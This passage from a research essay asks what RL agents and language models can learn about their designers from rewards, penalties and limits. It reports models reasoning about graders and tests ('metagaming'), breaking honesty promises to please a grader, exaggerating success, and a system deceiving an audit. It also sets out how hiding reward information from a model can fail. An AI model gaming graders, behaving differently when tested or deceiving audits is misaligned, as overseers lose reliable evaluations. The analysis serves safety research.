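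A better test would choose the rule at random and let the model answer without using the discouraged words. For the trip planner, the designers could toss a coin to decide whether to penalize the east or the west corridor, and train several models each way. They would then ask each model to pick, by number, the corridor its training had discouraged. The starting model can be right only half the time on average, so a higher score would mean that information from the reward had reached the answers. The designers could also ask why somebody might have set the penalty, and compare the answers with the starting model's guesses about the same corridor.

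Nobody appears to have run this test. If a penalty and a termination rule would have produced the same weights, as they can in the two-route building, even a model that passed the test could not identify which one its designers had used.

### Reasoning about graders

A language model may know something about graders that it did not learn from reward. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) studied a model that acted on beliefs about what reward models prefer. The researchers had instilled those beliefs by fine-tuning on documents, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, so the audit does not show that a model can learn a grader's preferences from the scores the grader gives.

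Evidence from reinforcement learning itself comes from o3, a reasoning model made by OpenAI. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines part of o3's training that aimed to improve its capabilities and came before any safety training. Successive versions of the model were given alignment tests, such as one that offered a chance to falsify a log. An earlier study by Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the share of responses in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training had not included alignment tests.

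This rise could mean that training taught the model to recognize tests, or that the model became more likely to mention what it already recognized. If it mentions a test only when it recognizes one, then

P(mentions a test) = P(recognizes it) × P(mentions it, given that it recognizes it)

For example, if the model recognized 40% of the tests throughout, the increase would mean that it went from mentioning about 5% of those to about half. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that the model did not become significantly better at telling real situations from tests when asked afterward. They suggest that its tendency to mention tests may have changed, rather than its ability to recognize them. In that case, reward mostly led the model to use knowledge it already had, which takes far fewer bits than teaching it the concept of a test.

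The researchers also counted metagaming, their term for any reasoning about scoring or oversight that lay outside the task's story. It became more common in both alignment and capability tests. In the log test, it increased even though the model's reasoning stayed about the same length. The model wrote about hidden tests, "watchers" and a "scoreboard". In one environment, it considered a growing range of possibilities for what the test rewarded. This looks more like a habit of guessing about graders than a stored description of a particular grader.

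The habit may depend on the situation. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that frontier models very rarely wrote about being tested in its environments. It treats this as a lower bound on their awareness, because a model might be aware of a test without saying so. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ordinary ChatGPT traffic.

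Højmark and colleagues tested whether such beliefs affect behavior. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A policy that earns high reward without any idea of a grader doesn't count. To measure it, they fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents said that the grader preferred one coding style, f, and that another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences. If R₁ and R₂ are how often the two copies use f, the score is

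Δ = log(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − log(R₂/(1 − R₂))

A positive score means the model sides with the grader. The researchers needed a conflict between authorities because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume users shared it. When the grader was one of the two authorities, the average score across 14 sets of coding tests trended upward during o3's training. The score changed comparatively little when neither authority was the grader, so the model had not simply become more responsive to invented documents.

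In another test, the model had to break a promise of honesty to complete a task. A late version of o3 broke it 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. On the scale of Δ, the gap between the two conditions grew from about 0.7 in the early version to about 4.2 in the late one.

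Because the documents supplied the beliefs in these experiments, the results show that reinforcement learning can make a model more willing to act on beliefs about its grader, but not that its own reward taught it those beliefs. The late model's rate of 87% was close to its rate before it read any documents, which could mean that it already expected graders to reward task completion. But the documents also made honesty more prominent, and both sets of documents lowered the early model's rate, so it is hard to interpret a comparison with the rate before reading.

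Anthropic's findings, as Højmark and colleagues summarize them, come closer to showing that training reward leaves a trace that affects behavior. Researchers used probes and found that Claude Fable 5 represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to exploit, and that this difference grew during training. When researchers altered the model's representation of the grader, its behavior changed and its training reward fell, which is evidence that it used information about grading. That information could still have come partly from its earlier training on text or from clues in the task.

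Some behavior that looks like reward-seeking may not involve beliefs about a grader at all. The online post *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". A reflex persists when the reason for it disappears. For example, a coding agent may keep exaggerating its success even after acknowledging that the user dislikes this, whereas a model pursuing the user's approval would stop. In the discussion below the post, one of the reward-seeking paper's authors objects that models do adapt to what they think graders want, and the post's author agrees that they sometimes do. They disagree mainly about how often this explains what users see. If the post's author is right about a given habit, then training has changed the model's behavior without leading it to any conclusion about whoever rewarded it.

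### Traits that travel through a judge's scores

Reward can also transmit information that its designers did not mean to include. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered a related effect in supervised training and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their experiment, in which a "teacher" model told to be obsessed with cats wrote sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers sometimes developed the same preference for cats. Researchers usually build the teacher and the student from the same original model, as in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). Earlier work treats this shared starting point as a condition for the effect, while the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to low-rank adapters.

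Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, extended the experiment to rewards. A small language model, the student, wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge scored each list by how likely the judge would have been to write it. The judge was a copy of the student's base model, instructed or fine-tuned to prefer one animal. The student trained with GRPO on its own lists and never received text from the judge. For comparison, an identical student trained with a judge that preferred a different animal.

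Kim and Choi ran 48 versions of the experiment and excluded two. In 17 of the remaining 46, the student's preference moved detectably toward its judge's animal. The effects were small. In a typical example, the relative probability of the two animal names differed by about 7% between the two students, and in several versions the students' actual answers barely changed. When the researchers removed only the difference between the two judges' scores, the transfer disappeared.

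The scores depended on incidental features of the lists. Judges of invented words favored letters that appeared in their animal's name, and judges of numbers were biased toward larger or smaller ones. Telling a judge to hate its animal rather than love it left much of the number-size bias unchanged, so the scores seem to have depended more on which animal the instructions named than on whether the judge was told to love or hate it. If designers described their worries in a judge's instructions, the scores might also carry some trace of that description. But Kim and Choi measured the student's preferences and did not test whether the student could report anything about its judge.

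They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family, because that judge's preference affected the scores of other lists. A handwritten penalty such as p involves no judge model, so this mechanism could not transmit the attitudes of the person who wrote it.

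## Agents that read rewards as inputs

Unlike a reward-blind language model, an agent that reads rewards as inputs has a record of its rewards. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that use such a record to solve new tasks without changing their weights, and that improve as their history of a task grows. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning.

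### Three ways to train an in-context learner

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network, which has a hidden state that serves as memory from one step to the next. At each step the network received the new state, its last action, the reward for that action, and a flag marking whether the episode had just ended. For each round of training, the researchers drew a new task at random and ran the network on it for several episodes. The hidden state persisted across those episodes and reset when the task changed. A standard policy-gradient method adjusted the weights to raise the total reward over all the episodes of a task, so the network did well only if it identified the task early. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as slow learning in the weights and fast adaptation in the hidden state.

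On bandit problems with five options and ten tries, the trained network earned an average reward of 6.7, compared with 6.6 for a close approximation to the best possible strategy and 5.0 for random choice. With 50 options and 500 tries, the network earned 438.9 and the approximation earned 463.7.

Duan and colleagues also trained a network to find a target in random mazes. The reward was +1 for reaching the target, −0.001 for hitting a wall and, to encourage speed, −0.04 for each time step. The network received these rewards as inputs. After a few steps, its history would show that the penalty for a time step is 40 times the penalty for hitting a wall, and that 25 steps cancel out the reward for reaching the target.

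*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used imitation instead. The researchers trained a separate conventional agent on each of many tasks and saved its whole learning history, including the early failures. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict each action from a long stretch of preceding states, actions and rewards. Because the recorded agents improved over time, the transformer has to reproduce that improvement to predict their actions accurately.

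One test, Dark Room, is a 9 × 9 grid with a hidden goal. The agent receives its own coordinates and a reward of 1 at the goal, so the reward is its only information about where the goal is. In a bandit test, odd-numbered options usually gave higher rewards during training, and even-numbered ones usually did afterward. The transformer handled this reversal better than RL², which suggests that it was learning from the new rewards rather than only recalling its training tasks.

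In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) gave a transformer a set of recorded moves from one task, each with its reward, and trained it to name the best action in a given state. On new bandit problems, this Decision-Pretrained Transformer explored about as well as hand-designed algorithms, although none of its training labels was an exploratory action.

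### What the robot would find in its reward history

Suppose the two-route robot keeps its rewards in memory, with p = 0.5 and the progress bonus in place. Once the robot has tried both routes, its memory contains these rewards, where −0.38 is the bonus of 0.12 minus the penalty:

| Move | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.38 | −0.06 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 0.12 |
| 4 | | 0.11 |
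| 5 | | 1.10 |

The invariance theorem does not rule out learning about the designers here, because a robot that receives its rewards one at a time gets each bonus before the bonuses cancel out.

The robot can also learn the size of a large penalty from its history. One step into W gives a reward of −0.88 if p is 1 and −4.88 if p is 5. An outside observer could not detect this difference in any practical number of the finished robot's runs. If the designers use a termination rule and correctly set the potential to zero at W, the step gives +0.30 and the episode ends, so the robot could distinguish that rule from a penalty of 0.81 after a single visit. It learns none of this if it never enters W.

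The history doesn't show how the designers arrived at each number, and they might have written −0.38 as a single entry. But the other rewards follow a pattern. Apart from the reward of 1 at G, moves toward G earn 0.13, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.10 as the distance shrinks. The step into W starts three moves from G, so by this pattern it should earn 0.12, but it earns 0.5 less. A system that spotted the pattern could guess both the formula for the bonus and the value of p.

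Reading the bonus can even change which behavior is best. The invariance theorem assumes that adding a bonus leaves the agent's observations as they were, which is false for an agent that reads its rewards. Suppose the designers of Dark Room added the robot's progress bonus, with the potential equal to minus one tenth of the distance to the hidden goal. From a cell d moves away, the bonus would be

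0.01d + 0.09 for a move toward the goal

0.01d − 0.09 for a move away from it

An agent that had learned this rule in other rooms could tell from its first move how far away the goal was and whether it had moved closer. Without the bonus, an agent that starts in the center can check at most 20 of the other 80 cells in its first 20-move episode. With the bonus, it can always reach the goal within 14 moves by reversing any move that earned a negative bonus. Although the bonus is potential-based, the agent learns from it what the designers knew about where the goal is.

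### Policies that receive a target return

A return-conditioned policy receives a total instead of separate rewards. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed treating rewards as commands to the policy, and *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) turned the proposal into a practical method. The training algorithm picks a moment in a recorded episode and adds up the rewards that followed. It then trains the policy to reproduce the recorded action when given the state, that total and the time remaining. *Decision Transformer* (2021) applies a similar idea to a transformer, which receives recent states and actions along with the return-to-go at each step, which is the sum of rewards from that step to the end of the episode.

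At deployment the future rewards don't exist yet, so an operator chooses a target total reward. After each move, software subtracts the reward earned and gives the agent the remainder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a low target may make the agent imitate mediocre episodes, while a very high one may be unlike anything in its training data. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) describes the ideal result as a family of policies, one for each target.

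Decision Transformer adds up rewards without discounting them. With p = 0.5, the robot's rewards sum to 0.83 on the short route and 1.40 on the long one. If training went well, an operator who asks for 1.40 gets the long route and one who asks for 0.83 gets the short route through W. At S, the policy receives only the requested total, which combines the goal reward, the penalty and all the bonuses.

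The bonus doesn't cancel here either, because the designers built it for γ = 0.9 and these totals are not discounted. It adds 0.33 to the short route and 0.40 to the long one. Even with no penalty on W, the long route would have the higher total, 1.40 against 1.33, so an operator who asked for the maximum would send the robot the long way only because of the bonus. If the designers computed the bonus with γ = 1, it would add 0.3 to each route.

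A policy that keeps its earlier targets in memory can recover each reward by subtracting the next target from the current one. After the first move on the long route, the target rises from 1.40 to 1.46, so the reward was −0.06. A policy that received only the current target and state couldn't do this subtraction. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) notes that rewards can be recovered from successive targets and argues that, under standard assumptions, the earlier targets are redundant for choosing actions.

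The target at deployment reflects what the operator wants now and perhaps what the operator believes is achievable. Unlike a reward, it isn't feedback on anything the policy did. Moeini and colleagues' survey excludes many return-conditioned methods, including Decision Transformer, because these methods don't show improvement from experience in context. If the designers added a new penalty after training, such a policy would have no learned procedure for discovering it by trial and error.

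### Language models with scores in their prompts

The agents described so far needed specialized training to learn from rewards. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) report in *Reward Is Enough* that general-purpose language models can already do this. In their method, a model attempts a task and receives a score. The next prompt contains the task, the earlier attempts with their scores, and an instruction either to try something different or to aim for a higher score. The word "Reward" appears before each score.

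In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 solved 90% of 100 problems over 50 rounds with this method. Choosing the best of many independent attempts solved 49%, and two methods based on written self-criticism solved 44% and 47%. GPT-4.1 also produced the scores, following a scoring prompt from the researchers, so it could have worked out most of the information in the scores itself.

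Another test used scores based on information the model lacked. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 mini the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended and asked it to write their abstracts. The score was the share of the real abstract's wording that appeared in the model's version. The best of 1,024 independent attempts averaged 0.44, while the model reached 0.59 over 200 rounds when it was shown its scores. This measure doesn't penalize extra words, so some of the gain may have come from writing longer abstracts. Still, the scores appear to have conveyed something about a text the model had never received. A model could learn about a designer's hidden preferences in the same way if its scores depended on them.

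Song and colleagues also studied the attention heads of another model, Qwen3-32B. These components control which earlier text influences the next word. The researchers randomly labeled the model's earlier answers with a reward of 1 or 10. In 597 of 2,048 heads, attention to an answer was significantly correlated with its label, compared with about 102 expected by chance. More than half of those 597 heads attended more to answers labeled 1 than to answers labeled 10.

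*Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) disputes the comparison with reinforcement learning, arguing that a model given a list of attempts and rewards in its prompt is doing something closer to learning from examples. Song and colleagues found that performance dropped when they set every reward to zero, so the rewards do affect performance, but a model could be using them mainly to decide which earlier attempts to copy. The dispute matters less for what the model can learn about its designers, since the rewards are in its prompt either way.

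In ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments, some of those rewards look like shaping terms. In one prompt that Song and colleagues reproduce, the agent's task is to change the state of water. It had earned 3 points for entering the bathroom, 66 for focusing on the water there and 2 for turning on a stove. These rewards show what the game's designers counted as progress, and a model that knows some physics could probably guess the rest of their plan.

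Rewards in a prompt are also dated, at least implicitly. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys agents whose environment changes as they accumulate a history, including cases where the reward itself changes. Such an agent has to work out which of its past rewards still apply. If entering W earned 0.12 last month and −0.38 today, the robot's history shows that something about the task changed. A system with the right background knowledge might suspect that someone had intervened after an accident.

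A model normally loses what it learned from its prompt when the prompt is removed. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) describes a method, *Experience Distillation*, that trains the resulting improvements into the weights, so the model can keep them without the original experience. Gradient updates can therefore preserve information that the model first received as input.

### Scores, error messages and resets

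Designers who remove the reward number from an agent's input may leave other signs of the reward. Run and Ding define in-context reinforcement learning by how the agent adapts, whatever form the evidence takes. They list feedback, retrieved memories and summaries among the possible forms.

If the ScienceWorld designers deleted every reward from the prompt, the agent would still read that an attempt failed because it exceeded the maximum number of steps, and it would still get error messages when the game didn't recognize a command. It would also read a warning in the task description that misusing the "focus" command ends the session.

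A coding agent that can run tests also sees its reward if that reward is the share of tests passed, even though the test results aren't labeled as a reward. If the designers also subtract points for long programs, the test results don't show that penalty.

Rewards can also influence an agent through its written instructions. *TextualRL* (Huai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a group of attempts at the same task to propose edits to these instructions, then uses rewards on separate validation tasks to determine whether to adopt them. Across six benchmarks, this raised accuracy by an average of 24.4 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 15.3 for Qwen3.8-27B. An agent could follow such instructions without receiving a score. If a trip planner's instructions included "plan around the staff area", that would be a clearer statement of the designers' wish than a reward of −0.38.

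Even a reset can be informative. Suppose that entering W ends the episode in half of all buildings, and that a robot with memory makes several attempts in each building. It receives no rewards as input, and there is no progress bonus. If it enters W and finds itself back at S, it can conclude that W ends the attempt. Always taking the long route earns 0.6561 per attempt. Trying W first earns an average of 0.405 on that attempt, because half the time the robot gets nothing. On every later attempt, the robot knows which route is better and earns an average of 0.733. Testing W therefore loses 0.251 on the first attempt and gains about 0.077 on each later one, so training would favor it if the robot had at least five attempts in each building.

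If there is a penalty on W, this robot enters W, continues to G and observes exactly what it would have observed with no penalty, so it has nothing to remember about the penalty. Removing the reward number from its inputs therefore hides a penalty much better than it hides a termination rule.

### Adapting to a reward and inferring a designer

All of these agents can learn what earns reward, which is the second level of designer knowledge. The evidence that they infer anything about the people who set the reward is much weaker.

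Lee and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, a Decision-Pretrained Transformer is equivalent to posterior sampling, a method that draws a plausible task and acts optimally for it. If T is the task and h is the history, the probability of drawing T is

P(T | h) ∝ P(T) P(h | T)

This formula doesn't include D, the facts about the designers. Those facts wouldn't help the transformer choose an action, because once T is fixed, the best action is the same whoever designed the task. Training on best actions therefore creates no pressure for the network to represent D. Moeini and colleagues report a still simpler hypothesis, that early in-context learners find the most similar training task and act as if they were in it.

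Knowledge of D becomes useful when the same designers have built several tasks. A robot that lost reward in one building's staff area might do better by avoiding staff areas in the next. But it could learn that staff areas carry penalties in some groups of buildings without any concept of a person who chose the penalties.

A language model does have that concept, and with −0.38 in its prompt, it also has the evidence that a reward-blind model lacks. It could infer that the designers worry about people in W.

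Whether models make this inference unprompted is harder to establish. Song and colleagues label each number as a reward and usually tell the model to aim for more, so their results can't show that a model would infer on its own that somebody was scoring it. Their tests also measure performance, which can improve without the model thinking about the scorer. In a much less controlled setting, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation seemed motivated mainly by understanding how its scorer worked, rather than by stealing the answers. But an agent could want to know what a scorer checks without asking why anyone chose those checks.

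A more direct test would keep the rewards the same and change what the model is told about their source. Researchers could give two copies of a trip planner the same history, including the reward of −0.38 for entering a staff area, and tell one copy that a person chose the rewards and the other that a random number generator did. Both would then plan a trip in a new building, where the history contains no rewards and the shortest route crosses a room full of people. A planner that treats the penalty as evidence of a person's concerns should avoid the room more often when told that a person chose the rewards, while one that only adapts to rewards should plan the same way in both cases.

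Mentioning a person might make a model more careful in general, so the researchers would need two more copies whose penalty was on an empty storeroom. If A is how often a copy avoids the occupied room, the effect to look for is

(A_person, staff − A_person, storeroom) − (A_random, staff − A_random, storeroom)

A clearly positive value would mean that the model had inferred something about the designer from the penalty and acted on it in a situation the rewards had never covered.

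## Ways to keep shaping from informing the policy

Designers can keep shaping from informing the policy through its inputs by removing rewards from those inputs. They also have to remove anything the policy could use to work out the rewards, such as successive return targets or the test results that determine a coding agent's score.

However, hiding the reward from the agent prevents it from adapting when the reward differs between tasks. If entering W carried a penalty of 0.5 in only half of all buildings, a robot that could see its rewards could try W once in each building and then keep to the better route. A robot that couldn't see its rewards wouldn't know which buildings had the penalty, so it would do best by taking the long route everywhere. The loss may be larger for a coding agent, because it also uses test results to find its mistakes.

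Designers can stop the system from learning about them by analyzing the reward code if they withhold the code, its documentation and any published account of it from the system's tools and training data. Under this restriction, an agent couldn't help engineers maintain the training code, and if the designers publish nothing, outsiders can't check the design. A less restrictive option is to give the system a copy without the revealing names and comments, although it could still see the penalty itself.

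### Weakening the gradient route

If designers use only potential-based terms, a fully trained robot's route shows no trace of the shaping. But they can't use these terms to keep the robot out of W, because that requires changing which route is best. The restriction allows bonuses that speed up learning but rules out most penalties that would work, and those penalties reveal more about what the designers fear. Even with the restriction, a Q-network or a shared critic can still store the bonus.

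Training a separate critic and deleting it afterward removes one store of information about the shaping, but shaping can still inform the policy. This method also requires training a second network, and the policy loses any useful features that a shared critic would have helped it learn.

Designers can go further with distillation, training a fresh network to copy the policy's actions and then discarding the original. If they use no other reward data, the data-processing inequality means the copy can't contain more information about the reward than the original's actions do. For example, a copy that learns only which route a Q-network chooses has no record of the 0.3 that the progress bonus added to the network's outputs.

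How much evidence a copy of the policy preserves depends on what the designers train it to match. An entropy-regularized robot with the same penalty takes the short route 3% of the time. A copy trained to match that probability preserves the evidence about p, while a copy trained on the more likely action alone preserves only the fact that the long route is better.

Distilling the policy into a student requires another training run and probably loses some performance. The students that Zhu and colleagues trained were less accurate than their teachers, although the students' tiny adapters made the task unusually hard. For a language model, a network trained from scratch would also have to repeat the original training on text. Starting from the same base model takes less compute, but it recreates the usual conditions for subliminal learning.

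### Limits in place of penalties

Designers could also block access to W and drop the penalty. The reward then doesn't depend on how they feel about W, so it carries no information about those feelings.

The robot may still detect the lock. If it tries the door and stays at S, it loses a move, which reduces the value of the long route from 0.6561 to 0.59. Training would therefore teach it not to try the door. A language model that encountered the same door might also reason about who locked it and why. The information is now in the environment instead of the reward, so the bound on the reward channel doesn't apply to it.

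Software can hide the limit better by deleting the short route from the robot's list of moves. With one move left at S, the policy chooses it with probability 1, the gradient of log π is zero, and θ stays at its starting value of 0, so the weights contain nothing about W. But if the robot later works somewhere without that software, it will take the short route half the time, while a robot trained with the penalty would have avoided it. Designers who rely on such limits have to maintain them wherever the system operates.

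### Differential privacy

A different approach is to let the reward reach the weights but blur it with noise. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the output of a randomized procedure can reveal about its input. A procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two neighboring inputs d and d' and any set Z of possible outputs,

P(M(d) ∈ Z) ≤ e^ε P(M(d') ∈ Z) + δ

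A small ε means the two inputs produce nearly the same distribution of outputs. The number δ, usually tiny, allows for rare failures. Any calculation on a private output is also private, a property called immunity to post-processing.

The definition of "neighboring" determines what the guarantee hides. In a medical database, neighbors might differ in one patient's record. *Privacy-preserving Q-Learning with Functional Noise in Continuous Spaces* (Wang and Hegde, 2019) instead treats two reward functions as neighbors if they never differ by more than 1. By that definition, a design with p = 0.5 and one with no penalty are neighbors in the robot's building.

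When δ is 0, seeing the trained system can multiply an observer's odds between two neighboring designs by at most e^ε. The same inequality limits how well the penalty can work. Suppose training produces the right route with probability q under either design, which means the long route with the penalty and the short route without it. The guarantee then requires q ≤ e^ε(1 − q), or

q ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

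| ε | Largest change in the observer's odds | Highest possible share of training runs with the right route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 5 | 148 times | 99% |

Designers add a penalty to change what the robot does, so privacy strong enough to hide whether the penalty exists also stops the penalty from working reliably.

Wang and Hegde wanted to protect a Q-network that outsiders could query at any number of states. Earlier methods needed more noise as the number of states grew, so they failed when the states were continuous. Wang and Hegde draw a random function and add it to the network's outputs during training, both when the agent chooses actions and when the algorithm computes its targets. On a small artificial task, the agent needed more experience to reach the same return when more noise was added. At ε = 0.45, the new method did much better than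 two older ones, which didn't improve at all during training.

Wang and Hegde also explain that the guarantee extends to a separate policy if the policy learns only from the protected Q-values, because that is post-processing. In most policy-gradient systems, however, the policy's update uses the rewards directly through the usual advantage estimates, so protecting the critic is not enough unless the designers add noise to the policy as well.

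### Attempts to reconstruct a protected reward

Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021), in *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, tested such guarantees on agents trained with eight private algorithms in 24 small grid worlds, at privacy levels from ε = 0.1 to no privacy. They used inverse reinforcement learning to reconstruct the reward from each policy and a description of its environment, then measured how far the result was from the real reward.

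The reconstruction error did not depend on ε. Prakash and colleagues conclude that a private policy doesn't imply a private reward, and some of their reconstructions picked out obstacles and rewarding areas. But the error was about as large for policies trained without privacy. Many rewards fit the same behavior, so the program may have made errors that had little to do with the noise. If so, the test couldn't have detected much benefit from privacy. The functional-noise method gave the same error at every setting and performed significantly worse at the task than the other methods.

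Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) argue in *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* that the guarantee itself is a poor fit for the problem. Two rewards with similar numbers can rank every policy in the same order, so hiding which one the designers used may hide little that matters. For example, an observer who can't tell a penalty of 0.5 from one of 0.6 still knows that the designers preferred the long route.

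They also examined an older method that makes an agent as unpredictable as possible while still earning a required minimum reward. They proved that an observer with complete data on the agent's behavior can recover a reward that ranks all policies correctly, provided the minimum is above what random behavior would earn. The observer can tell which route the reward favors from even a faint preference for the long route. In experiments, ten recorded runs were enough to recover rewards whose best policies earned nearly the maximum.

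One method trains the agent to visit misleading places as often as it can while still earning the required minimum. With the better of its two versions, the recovered reward had a correlation of 0.03 with the true reward in a four-room grid, compared with 0.09 for functional noise. In random environments the correlations were 0.30 and 0.31. The other version did worse than noise in all three environments where the two were compared. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) addresses a related problem, in which the observer knows the possible reward functions but not which one the agent trained on.

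Deception does nothing to stop the reward from informing the policy. Chirra and colleagues train the agent on a weighted sum of the true reward and a decoy, so the policy's parameters depend on both.

### Noise in the reward itself

In *Differentially Private Reward Functions in Policy Synthesis for Markov Decision Processes*, Benvenuti, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) add noise to the reward before computing a policy. By the post-processing property of differential privacy, everything computed from the noisy reward has the same privacy guarantee. In their simulations, privacy at ε = 1.3 reduced the total reward by as little as 5% on average.

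Noise can do much more harm when the outcome depends on one number. Suppose the robot's designers want to hide changes of up to 0.5 in p, with ε = 1.3 and δ = 0.01. The formula that Benvenuti and colleagues use gives a noise standard deviation of about 1. If the designers add this noise to a penalty of 0.5 and leave the other rewards unchanged, the noisy penalty falls below 0.1539 in about 36% of training runs, and in those runs the robot learns to go through W.

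With a penalty of 5, the same noise would send the robot through W in fewer than one run in a million. Benvenuti and colleagues give designers guidelines for choosing values so that states to avoid remain unattractive after the noise is added. The noise then hides the penalty's exact size but leaves its existence obvious, and its existence is what someone worried about revealing designers' knowledge would need to hide.

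### Protecting users rather than designers

Much of the later work protects the people whose data train a system. Rio, Barlier and Colin (2025), in *Differentially Private Policy Gradient*, cap how much each user's episode can change the policy and add noise to the combined update. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, the private agent scored 496, against 493 without privacy, but tripling the noise lowered its score to 376. On the one-legged robot Hopper, adding privacy lowered the score from 2,208 to 645, even though the privacy guarantee was much weaker.

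*Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (He, 2026) protects each user's reward function and the record of what happened. As the number of episodes grows, the loss due to privacy provably grows more slowly than the bound on the algorithm's loss without privacy. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) makes a private estimate of the reward, then derives the policy from it.

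In the methods of He and of Rio and colleagues, neighboring inputs differ in one user's episode, so the methods don't protect a penalty that designers apply to every user. If a thousand training episodes pass through W, deleting one leaves 999 that contain the same −0.5 penalty.

All these guarantees limit what an observer can infer from a system's outputs. When the outputs include the weights, the limit also covers anything the policy could compute from them, so privacy for a reward function indirectly restricts what the policy can learn. But it only prevents the policy from telling neighboring rewards apart. A language model could still have learned from its training text that offices contain people and that designers often penalize robots for getting in people's way.

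### Training against an adversary

Designers could instead target the forbidden fact directly. The discussion below Paul Christiano's 2021 post *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* describes the idea as a game. The model computes its internal states, an adversary tries to extract the fact from them, and training changes the model until the adversary fails. One way to write the model's objective is to minimize

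L_task − μ L_adv

where L_task is the model's error on its task, L_adv is the adversary's error, and μ sets how much the designers care about secrecy. The adversary meanwhile trains to make L_adv small.

The game is easy to set up for the red light in the proposed probing experiment, because an adversary that can't find the light in the activations will be right only half the time. If the activations encode the light only because a shared critic required it, removing it won't necessarily make the robot's routes worse. But if the penalty on W depends on the light, removing the robot's memory of it lowers the robot's return.

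A fact about the designers is harder to remove because it is the same in every episode. An adversary that already knows that the designers worry about people in W can answer correctly without looking at the activations, so its success reveals nothing about the model. The discussion below the post makes this point about facts about humans in general. The formal solution is to make the fact a random variable that the adversary doesn't observe, but that would require repeating the whole training process in many worlds where humans are different, which nobody can do.

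Designers could instead start with an ignorant adversary and train it to answer questions about humans, but it might learn the answers from that training rather than from the model. They could prevent this by limiting its time or computing power, but a weak adversary might miss information that the model had scrambled rather than removed.

Designers can supply the missing variation for some facts about the reward. As in the coin-toss test with two corridors, they could choose at random which corridor to penalize, then give the adversary a trained copy of the policy without revealing the choice. This would test whether the adversary could infer the choice from the policy, but it would require many training runs. It wouldn't help with the fact that the designers care about people at all, because they can't vary that at random.

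The adversary's score also adds a new channel for information to reach the model. If the designers use the correct answer to compute that score, the answer affects the model's weight updates, which is what they were trying to prevent.

### Christiano's objection to hiding facts

Christiano's post is about a model that learns to predict what a human would say, although its designers want it to answer honestly. Hiding information about humans from the model might make this prediction harder and so favor honesty. He doubts this would work, because some information always leaks. For example, objects people make show something about how people think, and a model could reuse that knowledge. Training a model to answer questions may also give it enough information to infer how humans understand the world.

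He objects more broadly to what security engineers call security through obscurity. He worries about any method whose safety depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated learner. The designers' reasons for penalizing W are such facts. They stay the same while the system improves, and the designers can't easily replace them after a leak.

Christiano would prefer methods that work even if the AI has a good model of humans and of its training. But he sees some hope in making training too complex for the AI to reason about easily, by including other machine learning systems whose complexity can grow with it. He compares this to hiding a secret key rather than the details of a protocol. On that view, a reward file is more like the protocol, while a random choice of which outputs to audit is more like a key, because designers can keep changing it.

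The objection is strong against a plan that relies on ignorance alone, but weaker if ignorance is one of several safeguards. Suppose an audit misses one faulty system in 20, and half of those it misses know too little about their overseers to do serious harm. Then one faulty system in 40 could do serious harm, instead of one in 20. The bug argument in *Thoughts on Human Models* has this form, since it concerns what happens when another part of the design has failed. The benefit shrinks if the same growth in ability lets a system both deceive the audit and work out the hidden facts, as Christiano would expect.

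He also concedes that moderate leakage might be fine, although it would make him quite uncomfortable. This matters because none of the measures above removes every trace of a penalty while still letting it teach the policy something. Kumar and Garrabrant, by contrast, write that if human modeling is a bad idea, it is best avoided entirely, and that designers should probably decide early. They suggest that a system trained in a computer-generated virtual world is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. For a restricted system, training in a virtual world would probably remove far more knowledge of people than any change to the reward, but it would also give up most of what makes language models useful.

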